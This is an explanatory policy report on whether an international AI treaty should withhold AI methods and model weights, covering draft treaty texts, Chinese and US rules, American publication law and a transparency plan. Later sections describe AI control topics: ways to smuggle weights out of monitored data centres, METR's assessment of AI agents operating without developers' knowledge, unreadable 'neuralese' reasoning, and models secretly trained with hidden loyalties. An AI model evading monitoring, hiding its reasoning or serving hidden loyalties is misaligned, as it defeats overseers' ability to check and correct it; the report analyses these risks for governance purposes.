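# Withholding AI methods and model weights under an international agreement

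## What would be withheld, from whom, and what is public now

Under publication restraint, the parties to an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would agree not to publish specified AI methods or release specified model weights, the files that make up a trained model. It is part of a wider set of proposals for states to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. No such agreement exists yet. Anyone drafting one would have to decide what the parties may still publish, because published work is available to everyone, including a party that is secretly breaking the agreement.

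If two states agree to cap the computing power either may use to train a model, one could cheat by setting up a covert project with undeclared chips. The project would have far fewer chips than the leading companies, but the state that kept the agreement could end up supplying a good part of the work. The covert team could read the papers that the other state's researchers put online and try out the training techniques in them. When a company in that state posted a new model for download, the team could build on it instead of starting from scratch.

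The cap does not solve this by itself. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines a treaty roughly like this one and assumes that AI would keep improving under it, because better data and algorithms raise what a fixed amount of computing can produce. For that reason, Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt needs controls on research as well as chips.

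### Compute, methods and weights

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train, test and run models. It comes from physical chips that sit in buildings and draw electricity, and only a handful of companies can make the best ones, so inspectors have something to look for.

Methods are the know-how of building a model: algorithms, architectures, training recipes, code and ways of preparing data. Some of the most valuable methods can be described briefly. In a "mixture of experts" design, for example, developers build a very large network but switch on only a small part of it for any given task. A team would need to get many more details right to build one, but an engineer who has done it once can bring most of the important details to a new employer from memory. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes it harder to keep them from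 spreading.

Weights are the numbers, or parameters, that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), several Chinese models now have more than two trillion parameters. At one byte each, two trillion parameters make a file of about two terabytes. No one can memorise that much, so a thief has to copy the file over a network or onto a drive, and a security team can restrict access to it and watch for large transfers. However, Scher thinks corporate security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state.

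### Three kinds of restraint and three audiences

Discussions of secrecy in AI tend to run together three undertakings: not making a discovery, not publishing it, and not releasing weights.

An agreement can forbid the research itself. The draft treaty that Scher builds on would either ban or monitor a category of restricted research. If everyone obeyed a ban, there would be no new discoveries in that area to publish, but compliance is hard to check. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models took less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, and he knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. A ban also doesn't affect research that is already published.

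A promise not to publish would apply to a discovery that a company has already made, perhaps legally, and keeps to itself. It would have to cover public code repositories, technical reports and talks as well as journal papers, because computer scientists share work through all of them. Scher proposes that inspectors review some papers before publication to catch forbidden research. Withholding permitted research would go further than this proposal.

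Withholding weights is separate from withholding methods. A company can explain in detail how it trained a model without releasing the weights, and many companies instead publish the weights but withhold the training data and code. Published weights save a covert project the cost of a training run, while published methods help it make its next model better than the one it downloaded.

Methods and weights could be withheld from the other parties to the agreement, from allies outside it, or from the public. The other parties have the strongest claim to look inside a laboratory, because they need to know that it is keeping to the limits, but they may also be the rivals best placed to use what they see. A treaty between only the United States and China would leave out Britain, Japan and South Korea, whose governments might well expect the United States to share with them. Finke assumes a broader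 pact, signed by China and the NATO members, and still allows for non-signatories with some capacity to develop frontier AI. Anything released to the public would also reach everyone else.

The covert project's own government is a party to the agreement, so if the parties share methods only among themselves, the hidden team can get them from its government's delegation. Keeping the methods from the public would still hinder a company acting without its government's knowledge, a group of rogue academics, or a state that never signed.

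### What developers publish in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their strongest models but keep the weights private. Customers see a model's answers and learn little about how the company made the model. Google has changed its approach to publishing the most. Its researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, in 2017. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had tightened its vetting of papers and was delaying some it considered strategic by six months. That report is more than a year and a half old, and the policy may have become stricter or looser since.

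Commercial secrecy of this kind already achieves some of what a treaty would require. But companies have no obligation to other states to maintain it and can drop it when their interests change, so it is not publication restraint as this report uses the term.

Developers can also copy part of a closed model's capability by training another model on its outputs, a method called distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by Anthropic of industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models. In response, the company took measures that included stopping users from editing the record of a conversation, a technique that can expose the model's reasoning.

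By contrast, most of the leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download. The best known are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen series. ChinaTalk explains this as a follower's strategy, in which the companies gave up revenue by publishing weights and architectures but won trust and users around the world. They mostly keep their training data, the pipelines that prepare it and their training code private.

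There are signs that Chinese companies are becoming more cautious about what they release. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models before releasing them. Z.ai did release the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, after security reviews and after alerting organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems. These few product decisions do not amount to a policy, but treaty negotiators should not assume that Chinese companies will always release everything.

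In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, estimated that downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put two open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Test results are an imperfect guide to how useful a model would be to a covert project, and a model can keep pace on one kind of task while falling behind on another. Still, the two estimates are close, and Scher also places the open-source community "perhaps several months behind the frontier". Finke's figure of about seven months measures a different gap, the lead of American models over Chinese ones. The two gaps are easy to confuse because many of the strong open-weight models are Chinese.

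Under current practice, a hidden team could run a model a few months behind the best in the world without doing any research. That lag exists while the leading developers keep improving their models. If an agreement held them at a fixed level and left others free to release models up to that level, the gap would presumably close.

### What governments have done

The nearest thing to a state control on releasing models is a Chinese draft. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or licenses. Developers would need a licence to export the weights of a frontier model and also the private know-how behind it, such as source code, architecture design and techniques for more efficient training. A model would count as frontier if it met any one of these tests:

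- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures, among them overall performance, safety and volume of use.

By ChinaTalk's count, no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, though four had passed the second. The largest was at about a fifth of the first threshold.

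China's proposed export controls would cover both methods and weights, which is more than most export controls do, but they could have little effect on publication. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) notes that the proposal excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or published papers. For new releases, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, describes plans for automatic licences covering open-source release and cross-border research. If those plans go ahead, most open releases would face little more than paperwork. ChinaTalk also sees an incentive for companies to rush out large models before the rules become final.

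As of early December, the catalogue changes were still a proposal, but one part of the announcement took effect immediately. Exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the range of activities covered as unsettled. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. China is acting alone, and ChinaTalk classes the frontier-model rule mainly as protection of intellectual property, which is a different aim from denying help to a treaty violator.

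The United States has acted on chips and government purchasing but has not restricted publication. In October, federal civilian agencies were ordered to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). In November, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad. Officials have also discussed making American firms disclose their use of Chinese models, but *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that they have stopped short of restricting the models themselves. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*, reports that large American technology companies warned in an open letter in July that restricting open-weight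 models would undermine competition and drive more users to Chinese systems.

No agreement now in force between the United States and China restricts publication or limits the training of frontier models, so there is not yet a training limit to which a publication clause could be added. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, set out its agenda on 10 November: exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgment in command, and providing a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. His remarks, as relayed in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), do not mention publication. The closest item is testing before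 release, which concerns whether a model is safe to release, regardless of who may then download it.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how that would work or how anyone would monitor it. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that Trump also rejected any global regulation of AI in a speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city. A joint commitment on publication looks unlikely while that remains American policy.

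There is little precedent outside the two capitals either. The closest multilateral precedent Scher names for controlling the spread of capable models is a 2013 decision under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. The decision added an entry for "intrusion software", which concerns hacking tools rather than AI models.

### The four positions

States that reached an agreement could promise one another not to publish specified methods or release specified weights. They could instead publish methods and guard only the weights, so that every party could see how the others build their models but could not simply copy one. They could share methods, and perhaps some weights, with treaty partners and chosen allies while keeping them from the public. Or they could let developers release both and rely on compute limits to hold back a covert project.

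## The case for withholding methods and weights jointly

People who want the parties to withhold both methods and weights point out that a cap on compute does not stop methods from improving. If researchers keep publishing better methods, a covert project becomes more capable every year without adding chips. Governments can't take back a paper once thousands of people have downloaded it, though they can still recount chips, lower a cap or close a data centre.

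Scher starts from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) aim to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, because they fear it would escape human control and cause human extinction. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but defend it here because they don't think a halt could last without it.

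Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. They rely on a 2024 estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^24 operations when the treaty began would take fewer than 4 × 10^22 three years later. A little over a year after that, the number would drop below 10^22, and developers could train such a model without declaring it or seeking approval.

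The parties could keep lowering the thresholds, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters of chips. Scher and colleagues argue that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor such machines and think it would be wrong to try.

The threefold figure may overstate what a covert project would gain. It comes from years when a fast-growing research community was looking for improvements, and a treaty would presumably shrink that community. Scher also cites later work finding that several of the most important improvements help small and large training runs by different amounts, so a team with few chips may not get the full benefit.

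However, an average doesn't show sudden jumps. By the same 2024 estimate, the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The parties could see a steady decline in the compute needed and tighten the limits in time, but they might get no warning of a jump. A different approach to AI might also need much less compute than today's. People learn from far less data than current models do, which Scher and colleagues take as a sign that much more efficient algorithms are possible.

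The argument for guarding weights gets stronger as models become better at AI research. Today a covert project needs skilled people as well as chips. Scher expects that AI systems may come to do most of the research. At that point, a team with hidden chips and the weights of a capable enough model would not have to recruit researchers who might report it.

### What the MIRI draft would restrict

Article VIII of the draft defines restricted research. It covers:

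- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute needed;
- methods for training across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or for getting round the compute thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

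A Research Controls division, with a representative from each party, would classify restricted research as "controlled" or "banned". States would have to monitor controlled research in their territory and open it to the division for review, and they would have to prevent banned research. The division could reclassify research as the technology changed.

Article VIII covers publishing in a single paragraph, which lists it as one of eight ways a party must not assist or share banned research. Others include funding, hosting and teaching it. Scher and colleagues made the list long so that nobody could evade the ban by splitting a project between countries, for example by hiring an employee in a second country to operate chips in a third. The paragraph applies only to banned research. Article VIII does not require anyone to keep controlled research secret, nor does it require companies to stop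 describing methods they already use.

The MIRI draft is therefore mainly a plan to stop research. Withholding matters when someone breaks the ban or discovers something by accident. In practice, though, withholding might come first. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin with rules on publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

Under Article IX, which covers enforcement, each state would set up or designate an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and explain to them where the boundaries lie. The agency would also impose proportionate penalties. The draft does not set a scale of penalties, but Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

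The same agency would run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. Suppose a team working on medical scans finds a training technique that would improve almost any model. The team would report it instead of posting it online, and the agency would contain the finding and pass the report to the Research Controls division.

This creates a problem for anyone worried about covert state projects. Every party has a representative in the division, and Article X of the draft requires the treaty's technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. An accidental breakthrough would stay hidden from the public but go straight to the two governments best placed to exploit it in secret. The parties could agree to report a discovery without disclosing the method, but then they would find it harder to judge whether the discovery was an accident.

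To check on one another, the parties could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Article IX of the treaty text that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would also have them track researchers' whereabouts. Whether this is feasible depends on who counts as a researcher. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred people critical to frontier work. Top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

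Inspectors could watch the few hundred people closely, but the next breakthrough might come from someone else. The draft agreement allows clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. About half of the innovations in the estimate Scher cites needed fewer than 8. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a small group pursuing a new approach on common hardware would be hard to detect.

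Researchers could also move to a country outside the treaty. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, replies that the duty not to assist banned research would still apply to people abroad, so anyone who moved to continue such work would risk arrest. The coalition would also fund jobs in safer research, which would make former AI developers more expensive to hire away. The team accepts that algorithmic progress outside the coalition could, in the extreme case, cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects this would take a state with little compute many years.

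### Withholding as a way to gain time

In his 2026 paper, Scher lists 28 measures that could help states trust that a research ban is working. Two of them concern the spread of knowledge.

One measure is review before publication. Organisations and researchers whose legal work lies close to the ban would submit their results to the treaty's verification authorities, who would check them for restricted research, perhaps with automated classifiers to save time. This would catch honest mistakes, but people who know their work is illegal are unlikely to submit it.

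To use the review to restrict publication, the parties would have to add a second test of whether a legal result would help a covert project. If researchers develop their code in public from the start, a review of the finished paper would come months too late.

The other measure is to secure the algorithms and data that AI companies hold now. The data would include high-quality training environments, which are sets of practice tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. If the companies neither published nor leaked them, a covert project could learn only from open-source work. Scher thinks secrecy would still have some value after a theft, because the stolen methods might lag behind the frontier and the state that took them could keep them from spreading further.

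However, he concedes that this would only delay covert projects at first and "would not provide ongoing assurance that such projects have not advanced". A team that can't read about the latest methods can still invent its own. The other parties might know that it had started from behind, but not how far it had got since. Scher ranks the measures in each group by priority, and this one comes last of the three on proliferation. The two above it are preventing companies from developing AI systems that can automate AI research and stopping such systems from spreading.

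His concession weakens the case for relying on withholding to sustain the decades-long halt envisioned in the MIRI draft. For a shorter agreement, or one whose inspectors have a good chance of finding a covert project within a few years, an initial delay could be very valuable.

### Clearances and criminal penalties

A harsher proposal appeared in July 2026 in online replies to *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the scenario, governments control large computing clusters but make nearly all frontier methods public, a policy called total research transparency. A critic objected that researchers might then discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware.

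The critic proposed letting only people with security clearances work with advanced methods. Investigators would check that applicants led stable lives, were not political extremists and could not easily be blackmailed. Researchers would sign a document acknowledging that passing on what they knew was a serious crime. The United States and China would each keep officials and researchers in the other country's laboratories at all times. The rule would cover what researchers told each other in private as well as what they published.

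This argument rests on the claim that most AI progress depends on openly shared research. For example, Google's researchers published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. If the claim is right, ending such publication would slow the whole field, including companies that comply with the treaty. The critic considered that general slowdown the main benefit. This goes well beyond denying help to violators, and governments that want AI to keep improving under agreed limits would see the slowdown as a drawback.

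Others in the exchange pointed out that if each government had people inside the other's laboratories, both would learn of any breakthrough, and either could then run the new algorithm in secret. The critic accepted that this would still be very dangerous, but thought it better for two parties to have the algorithm than thousands, and thought any delay worth having. Another worry was that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, or to check a company's safety case, which is its structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

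The clearance proposal is only a sketch. Nobody in the exchange listed the methods it would cover or drafted a scale of penalties, and the list may be the hardest part to write.

### Defining what to withhold

The two MIRI-linked treaty texts differ in which methods they cover. The November 2025 draft covers training methods that would "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" reduce compute. *Article VIII* from *If Anyone Builds It* covers any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would make the models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also restricts all research into computer-based AI beyond machine learning. A technique that made a chatbot slightly cheaper to run could fall under *Article VIII* but probably not under the November 2025 draft.

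The narrower wording is harder to apply, though it sounds more reasonable. Scher cites practitioners' reports that many ideas do well in small experiments but fail in larger ones. A researcher with a promising small result would have to test it at scale to learn whether it will "dramatically" reduce compute, and the treaty might forbid that test.

A rule that allowed particular applications of AI but banned general methods could easily fail, as the history of the transformer suggests. Governments might require every project to name a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact, and ban any system that works equally well in another field. But Google's researchers presented the transformer as a system for machine translation, so a reviewer looking at the stated purpose would have seen a useful application. Testing it in other fields would have meant doing the research that the rule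 was supposed to prevent.

Scher and colleagues would leave such cases to the Research Controls division, which could answer researchers' questions and revise the categories. They compare it to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which makes everyday decisions about what counts as secret nuclear information. A standing body could respond faster than treaty negotiators. But companies would constantly press its members to narrow the rules, and researchers would have trouble planning work that might become illegal halfway through. In their 2026 paper, Scher and colleagues leave open where the boundaries should lie.

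### American law on publication

Vague categories would cause particular trouble in the United States, where courts presume that a prior restraint, an order to stop someone publishing, is unconstitutional. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that if the government classified AI research and used the classification to block publication, courts would treat this as a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show that publication threatened "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm.

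The government failed to meet that standard in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when it asked the Supreme Court to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a classified Defense Department study. The study's classification did not by itself prevent the newspaper from printing it, so the government had to ask for a court order.

The best precedent for withholding is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. A federal trial judge blocked the article. Then a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case.

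Later courts therefore have only one trial judge's ruling to consider, and it does not bind them. The judge also knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, said that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and they found no clear precedent for blocking publication over a speculative danger, even an existential one. A training method is also several steps removed from any harm, because someone would still need chips, data and time to build a dangerous system. The government might persuade a court that the damage would be irreparable but still struggle to show that it would be immediate.

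In the 1990s, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to export his encryption software. A trial court agreed that his code was a form of speech. On appeal, the judges did not extend this to object code, the version that only a machine reads. Mark and Scher think weights resemble object code, because people don't use trillions of numbers to explain ideas to one another. But the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because they are text that engineers write, read and discuss.

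If they are right, it would be easier for the US government to require a licence for releasing weights than to ban a paper. The government would have to set clear standards and decide promptly. A company that was refused a licence could ask a court to review the decision, and the government would bear the burden of proof. Mark and Scher also expect that Congress would have to pass a new law first.

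This is a forecast, since the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech. MIRI lists the paper under a revised title, as Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), and describes it as a starting point on a subject outside the team's expertise. The paper's doubts about classifying research still deserve some weight, because Scher, who supervised the work, is also a lead author of the draft treaty and would like such restrictions to succeed.

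A treaty would not remove the problem, because American courts do not allow treaties to override the Constitution. The United States might agree to withhold methods and then be unable to enforce the agreement against its own citizens.

Scher and colleagues point to existing laws that might help, but each has a gap. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government forbid an inventor from disclosing or even using an invention, and agencies have issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography patents. But the Act works through patent applications, and a researcher can post a method online without filing one. Export controls require an American company to get a licence before it shares controlled technology with a foreign national, even inside the United States. These controls generally exclude published information, so an engineer barred from explaining a method privately to a foreign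 colleague could still post it publicly. The export rules that China proposed in October have a similar exclusion.

Security clearances might solve part of this problem. Someone who signs a secrecy agreement in return for access to a guarded project accepts limits that the government could not easily impose on an outsider. These agreements would cover the staff of the leading laboratories, who know the most, but not a university researcher who worked out the same method independently.

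Punishing leaks is also difficult. Mark and Scher note that a public trial can expose more of the secret, so the government often drops such cases or handles them administratively.

### Checking that the parties comply

A ban on publication is easier to check than a ban on research because anyone can see what appears online. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects and analyses scientific literature as part of its nuclear inspections, and Scher suggests doing the same for AI. He thinks some people who defy the ban may publish openly because they believe in their cause. A government would have trouble denying that one of its companies had released forbidden weights, though inspectors might struggle to trace an anonymous upload. Either way, the discovery would come too late to keep the material from a covert project.

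A private transfer leaves no such trace. An engineer could explain a training method to a covert team in an afternoon. If a government ordered one of its own companies to share its methods with a secret laboratory, nothing would cross a border. The state would have published nothing, so it would appear to the other parties to be keeping its word. By checking publications, they could show that it was not supplying the rest of the world, but they would learn very little from this about whether it was supplying its own covert project.

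Proponents would use other means to find the covert project. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective, and suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. States could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, which would leave a covert team with far fewer outside ideas to draw on. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced.

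Withholding could also help inspectors who examine the code used for training on declared chips. If an unpublished method turns up in that code, someone has probably done forbidden research or received its results. Once the method is public, finding it there is much weaker evidence, because the developer could have copied it. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors who allowed only methods on an approved list could still object, but they would have lost a clue to where the method came from. As Scher acknowledges, this kind of inspection can't catch a covert project that both develops a method and trains its models on hidden chips.

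## The case for publishing methods and guarding only the weights

The AI Futures Project would publish nearly all AI methods, though it accepts that this would help a covert project. The policy, total research transparency, comes from its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of 2030. Companies in both countries let the public see their algorithms, code, experiments and training runs almost as soon as their own staff do. They withhold the weights, much of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive information.

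The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to his 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

They would guard the weights because a stolen model would speed up covert projects and make misuse easier. They think a leak would not necessarily be fatal, but they expect strong security to become necessary once AI systems match the best human experts. The plan would also ban new advanced open-weight models, but Kokotajlo said in a reply to the blogger 1a3orn's *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that it would still work without that ban.

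### How information would leave a data centre

The plan separates data centres into research sites, where companies would train models and run experiments, and serving sites, where they would run approved models for customers. Anyone could send requests to a serving site, but only verified model outputs could leave it. AI systems that do AI research would stay at the research sites, under stricter control.

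The companies would go on owning and operating the research sites. Several would share a campus, where American and Chinese auditors would use monitoring devices to make sure that each company logged its activities. The information would go into three databases:

- An opaque internal database would hold the weights, the numbers a model produces internally as it runs, some datasets and some training settings. No person, inside or outside the company, could look at it directly.
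- A transparent internal database would hold everything else, including code, prompts and the reasoning that AI systems write out as they work. Only people on the site could read it directly.
- A public database would record everything that enters or leaves the site, including what researchers do on the machines.

Suppose an academic in Brazil wants to know how a company trained its newest model. She could request the training code, or ask an AI system to search the internal database and write her a short report. The site would send her the answer and put a copy in the public database, where anyone could read it for free. She could also buy computing time at the site and experiment on a half-trained model, with the same access as the company's researchers.

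All these answers would share one outgoing channel, capped at about one megabyte a second, and people would bid for space on it. A one-terabyte model would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to pass through. The text of a long technical paper might fill 200 kilobytes and would pass through in a fifth of a second. The cap would therefore make weights slow to steal but do almost nothing to hold back methods.

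Still, 11.6 days is not long. A thief who used the whole channel would have to outbid everyone else for that time, and a copy of everything sent would go into a public database, so someone would probably notice. A more careful thief might hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking reports. With one percent of the channel, that would take a little over three years, and the model would be out of date by then.

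Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that stealing weights over the network would take decades. At full capacity, the channel would carry about 630 terabytes in 20 years, so the theft would take that long only if the model were enormous or the thief could use only a tiny share of the channel. For a one-terabyte model, the bandwidth cap gives auditors time to notice a theft, but they would have to spot it in the logs.

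The cap doesn't cover every route. Companies would have to move each new model from a research site to the serving sites, and that link needs far more capacity than the public channel. Guards would have to search people for drives as they left. Distillation would also remain possible, because customers would still receive the model's outputs.

### What outsiders could do with the methods

The AI Futures Project favors publishing methods mainly because governments would then regulate AI better. The two governments would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to build yet, decide which new architectures to allow, and judge each company's safety case. If methods stayed secret, most of the experts who knew enough to advise them would work for the regulated companies.

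Officials could instead show the evidence in confidence to academics and rival companies. Rivals would be glad to point out a competitor's recklessness, but they would share its interest in weak rules for the whole industry. If the evidence were public, anyone could look for mistakes in a safety case, and courts could more easily oversee both the companies and the regulators.

METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, has some experience with the drawbacks of secrecy. In early 2026 it examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without their developers' knowledge. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the assessment, described the process in a post for Planned Obsolescence.

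METR had to plan its argument before it saw the evidence, because it could only ask questions with an obvious link to the risk of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. It could ask whether a model reasoned in English or in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read. All four companies said their models didn't reason in neuralese. But METR couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, and such a description might have revealed a danger nobody had thought to ask about. Cotra repeats a friend's comparison to a security inspector who can't see a building's blueprints and has to ask the staff whether they know of any unlocked doors.

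The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. Because the companies could also redact what they had supplied, only a very small group at METR could discuss all of it for several months. In a related exercise, one employee spent three weeks hiding from his manager how the work was going. When METR could talk to more people, many new considerations came up.

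METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) supports much of this account. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could have withdrawn without public notice. METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its main findings. But the companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, and METR said they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

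Some of these problems arose because the companies took part voluntarily. A treaty could give inspectors a legal right to ask open-ended questions and stop companies from dropping out, even if nothing were published. But a small group bound to secrecy still couldn't test its reasoning on outside experts. Cotra would prefer total research transparency but expects that governments will most likely have to settle for something more limited, built on outside audits like METR's.

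Publication would also let more people work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Most people with the right skills work outside the leading companies and can't study their newest models in any depth. Under the plan, they could buy computing time, test ideas on the latest model and see everyone else's results.

The AI Futures Project also expects companies to put less effort into finding better methods if they can't keep them secret. Its main example is neuralese, which is reasoning that people can't read. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in text, because people can check it for signs of trouble. But each company has a reason to work on neuralese in case a rival develops it first. If all their research were public, each could see that no rival was seriously trying. A company that succeeded would make its own models harder to monitor and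 immediately give its competitors the same advantage.

Government audits without publication would not change the incentive in this way. A company could still keep neuralese from its rivals, and it would have a motive to persuade the auditors that the technique was safer than it looked.

However, publication also speeds research up, because everyone can build on each result, as other companies did with the transformer. Academics would still want the credit for a new method, and a company might profit from being the first to use one. It is hard to tell whether discovery would slow down or speed up overall. The AI Futures Project treats the incentive as a second layer of defence behind direct limits on new methods.

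Public logs would make it harder to cheat on declared machines, though hidden machines would not appear in them. A company planning an illegal training run could learn how a small team of auditors works and plan around it, but it couldn't predict what thousands of outsiders would check. Governments could also use broader rules. For instance, many AI companies say they try not to put "too much training pressure" on a model's written reasoning, but "too much" would be difficult to define in a treaty. Cotra argues that researchers at competing companies could see a doubtful case for themselves and object in real time.

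The last main argument is that publishing methods would help expose hidden loyalties. A developer could secretly train a model to favour the company or a government, and the model might then advise voters or help run an army. If the developer had to publish each step of training, outsiders could compare that record with the developer's public statements. The AI Futures Project thinks this would nearly eliminate the danger, unless the American and Chinese governments colluded. That seems too confident, because some of the training data would be in the opaque database, where no person could read it, and people would have to trust automated checks to find anything suspicious there.

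### Poor regulation or covert projects

Greater transparency would let covert projects learn more methods, but it would also help governments write better rules. The AI Futures Project recommends publication mainly because it worries more about poor regulation than about covert projects. It also thinks openness would make it much harder for companies and governments to abuse their power.

This judgement depends on how large a covert project could be. In the scenario, nearly all AI chips are in declared data centres, and a project using smuggled chips can't keep up. Someone who expects inspectors to miss a much larger project could accept everything the group says about regulation and still want to withhold methods.

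How much publication would help a covert project also depends on how much would leak anyway. The AI Futures Project thinks it would be extremely difficult to protect methods from the most capable states. It guesses that about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak under its own proposal, and nearly half even if researchers worked inside a guarded site and published only approved reports. If that is roughly right, publication would give a covert project some help, but much less than if the methods would otherwise stay completely secret.

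People without a covert data centre could also use published methods. They could improve an open-weight model they had already downloaded by applying a new training technique, and guarding the weights of newer models would not prevent this.

The group concedes that openness might discourage some safety research, even though the policy is meant to produce better evidence about safety. A company might avoid testing how its model misbehaves if it had to publish embarrassing results, but might run the same test if only auditors and a few other companies would see them. Regulators could make some tests compulsory, but they would have to know which ones to ask for.

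The leading companies would probably object too, since secret methods help keep them ahead of their competitors. Large parts of the US executive branch would probably also object, because governments generally don't like giving useful information to rivals. Cotra says the policy would mean "strong-arming the world's most powerful companies" into giving up enormously valuable intellectual property. The United States would also have to give up much of its lead over China.

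Not everyone at those companies dislikes the idea. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who disagrees with parts of the plan but praises its push for transparency and wider access. Barak was giving his own opinion, and OpenAI might well disagree if it had to publish its training code.

### Slowing the discovery of new methods

The AI Futures Project expects methods to leak, so its main protection is for the governments in the agreement to limit the development of new ones. AI would then improve mainly because companies trained larger models on declared chips. A covert project would benefit less from this kind of progress, because it can't copy a data centre the way it can copy a published method.

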